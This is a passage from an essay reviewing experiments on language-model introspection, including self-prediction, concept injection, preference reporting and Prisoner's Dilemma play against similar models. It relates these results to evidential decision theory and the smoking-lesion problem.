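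In the basic test, a model predicts some feature of its answer to a question before answering it, such as whether the answer would be an even number. Researchers then ask the question separately and check the prediction. A high score means little by itself, because if a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, anyone who knows this can be right 80% of the time by always guessing "even". Researchers therefore train a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour to predict the same answers. If the first model does better, it is presumably using something that is not in the record, most likely its own internal states.

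Comparing a model's predictions of itself with an outsider's also matters for decision theory. Suppose a doctor would learn something about a smoker's genes from seeing her smoke. The smoker can avoid learning the same thing from her own act only if she already knows more than the doctor does. A model that predicts itself no better than an outsider probably lacks that extra knowledge.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) first reported in 2024 that a model can have an advantage in predicting its own answers. After training on a record of its own answers, Llama 70B predicted them correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same record, was correct 31.8% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap. But the models failed to predict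 longer outputs, including details such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own behavior by *self-simulation*: it internally works out what it would answer, then reports the feature of that answer it was asked about. Liu and Price's guest does something similar when his landlady asks whether he expects to order toast, since he answers by deciding. Self-simulation could make a model very good at predicting its acts without giving it any information about why it performs them.

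The test is also weak if the outside model differs greatly from the target. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to its states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this similarity in a study of 21 openly available models. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and separately measured the probability it assigned to each sentence. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model, such as a version trained from a different random starting point.

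Song and colleagues compared models' answers about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to them. On 294 pairs of sentences about which the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. After the researchers allowed for how similar two models were, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the other model's. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not, so both results can be right. But the later study shows that when a model predicts itself better than a dissimilar model does, this is weak evidence that it has special access to itself.

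Training does not reliably produce an advantage either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both became much more accurate, but each model predicted the other just as well after training on the other's record, so the improvement came from the record. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), an overview, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which is fair. The positive results come mainly from short answers and trained models, and they weaken as the outsider becomes a better match.

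### Labels that a model can guess from the question

In other experiments, researchers ask models about their internal states instead of their outputs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the numbers that pass between them are its *activations*. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, show the model some sentences with their group labels, and ask it to label new ones. If the model succeeds, it appears to have access to its activations.

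Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show that the model may be answering from the sentences alone. Simple classifiers that they trained on the input alone, before the model had processed it, did as well as the model. When they defined the groups so that the labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

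They found the same problem in a study of conflicting information, in which a prompt might include a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to rate, on a three-level scale, how strongly their internal states favoured the remembered answer or the false one. Their ratings were correct 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% to 57% for classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

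An accurate report based only on the question could still serve as a metatickle, but it could not reveal a state that the question gives no sign of. If two smokers face the same cigarette and only one has the urge to smoke, a report based only on the cigarette will be the same for both.

### Changing a state and asking about it

To rule out such clues, researchers can alter the activations themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models from the company Anthropic. The procedure, called *concept injection*, works as follows:

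1. Record the model's activations as it reads a request to talk about a particular word, such as "dust".
2. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference represents the concept.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its mind, and ask whether it notices one.
4. Add the difference to the activations while the model reads and answers the question.

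A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, identified it correctly, and did so before writing the word for it, since otherwise it might have inferred the thought from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The injections did not make it more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its reports. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

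A signal like this would be of limited use to the smoker. Suppose she notices her urge 20% of the time when she has one and never imagines one she doesn't have. If she notices an urge, she can be certain she has it. If she notices nothing, her credence in the urge falls only from 0.5 to 0.44, and her act would still be strong evidence. With the smoking rates used earlier, smoking would raise that credence to 0.76 and abstaining would lower it to 0.17.

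It is also unclear what the models detect. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these trials as injections. They could not tell prompt manipulation from injection even when "the prompt was manipulated" was a separate option, so they may have noticed only that something was odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise argues that models can detect an injection without access to its content. Lindsey did count a trial as a success only if the model identified the right concept, but only a minority of trials succeeded.

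Training greatly improves detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which a trained model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts not used in its training, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues object that training may add a mechanism for this one task and reveal nothing about a general ability. A special-purpose mechanism would be enough for the metatickle argument if it detected the desires that drive the model's choices, but an injected thought about dust is not such a desire.

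Lindsey's experiment on unintended outputs is closer to an ordinary act. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier state, which many people failed to do when an experimenter handed them the wrong photograph. This ability would also help a model avoid treating its own words as evidence from someone else. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most clearly, and newer models may do better.

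### Reporting a preference

The experiment closest to what Eells needs is about preferences. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a language model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with five hidden weights for how much different attributes mattered. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a great deal about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. The training data contained only choices, not the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights from the model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

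The model learned to choose long before it learned to report:

| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. At step 1,000, the model resembles the people Lewis had in mind, who act on desires they cannot identify. By step 3,000, although nobody has trained it to report anything, its reports are about as accurate as those of the people who chose between homes in Morris and colleagues' study.

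Even a correlation of 0.83 would be too low for the smoker. By the same rough comparison used for those people, it corresponds to a signal that is right about 91.5% of the time, and she needs one that is right nearly 98% of the time. The results also differed by model size. The model in the table has 32 billion adjustable parameters. Versions with 4 and 8 billion learned to choose well, but their reports became negatively correlated with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain why.

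The researchers also looked for a common source of the choices and the reports. For 32 new characters, they trained one add-on for the early version of the model and one for the late version, and estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to each task. The parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting in the late version (average similarity 0.34) than in the early version (0.08). In the early version, the preference affected choices most at layer 49 of 64, but affected reports most at layer 38. The researchers suspect that a preference stored so late comes after the layers that could put it into words. In a 14-billion-parameter model that had not learned to report accurately, training only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much better.

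A shared source matters because a report can be accurate by coincidence. If a gene changed the smoker's urge overnight, a report that repeated what she had learned about herself years ago would be wrong. The ranges of the two groups overlap, so the measure cannot show whether a particular model's report is reliable. The preferences also belong to fictional characters. The model may have learned a fact about Gregor Samsa and used it both to choose and to answer questions, much as a shop assistant can describe a regular customer's tastes. The model would then know what drives the choices, but this is not the same as knowing its own desires.

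### A network that experiments on itself

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tests whether self-knowledge improves choices. The system, a small artificial circuit with 24 components, disables each component in turn, then 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and records how much its output changes each time. A separate program, the *self-model*, learns from these records to predict the effect of disabling untried pairs.

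Over 30 runs, the self-model's mean error was 0.0138, on a scale that compares the change in output with the output's normal variation. When Tomaszewski scrambled the training records by giving each pair of components another pair's result, the error rose to 0.0740. So the self-model had learned which components depend on each other, not just how large the effects usually are.

The system then had to choose one of six untried pairs to disable, with as little disturbance as possible. Regret is 0 for the best choice and 1 for the worst:

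| How the system chose | Average regret |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.383 |
| By adding up the effects of disabling each component alone | 0.286 |
| By using the self-model | 0.261 |

The self-model clearly beat random choice, but its small lead over simple addition could be due to chance. It did far better than addition where two components back each other up, so that losing either does little harm but losing both does a lot, with a regret of 0.012 against 0.329. In ordinary cases, addition was nearly perfect and the self-model did worse.

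The self-model predicts the result of an intervention on the circuit, in the sense of Pearl's do-operator. It doesn't predict the system's choices or report the state that produces them. Similarly, a smoker could learn by experiment how various drugs affect her and still not know whether she has an urge today. The self-model also has no privileged access, because any outside program could learn the same thing from the same records. The experiment does show that a system can use predictions about itself to choose better, which most studies of introspection do not test.

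Binder and colleagues looked for a practical benefit from training language models to predict themselves. The trained models were not consistently better at coordinating with copies of themselves, although an agent that knows what it would do should be able to work out what its copy will do.

### Self-knowledge and Newcomb-like choices

Coordination with a copy is close to Newcomb's problem, because the agent's choice is evidence about what the copy will choose. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studies nine language models in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game that van Fraassen's two prisoners face. Each player either cooperates by staying silent or defects by informing on the other. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

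An example with invented payoffs shows how the score could matter. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the score p is the chance that the other player makes the same choice, then under EDT cooperating is worth 3p and defecting p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better once p exceeds 5/7, about 71%. Under CDT, defecting is better at every score.

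Six of the nine models followed the evidential pattern. They always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated from some point between 60% and 80% upward. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that the other player decides separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%, which fits neither theory. The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated did so mostly to increase their own payoff, not out of concern for the other player.

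The researchers supplied the similarity score, so these models did not need to know anything about themselves. In another version, the models read the other player's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves. This is closer to a test of self-knowledge, but the models tended to rate all other players as highly similar to themselves, as a model might if it were not examining itself. Some models also responded to scores that were only random noise.

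No published experiment seems to measure a model's knowledge of its own desires and then give it a choice where those desires cause both its act and the outcome. The early and late versions of Atkinson and colleagues' model would suit such an experiment, since they choose alike but only the late version can report the preferences behind its choices. Researchers could attach a penalty to one of the hidden preferences, such as a preference for quiet washing machines, so that choosing a quiet machine would be evidence of the penalty but wouldn't cause it. If the model followed EDT and Eells is right, the early version should avoid the quiet machine because choosing it would be evidence of the penalty, and the late version should take the machine it prefers. If both versions avoided the quiet machine, the late version could report its preference but would not be using that report to choose.
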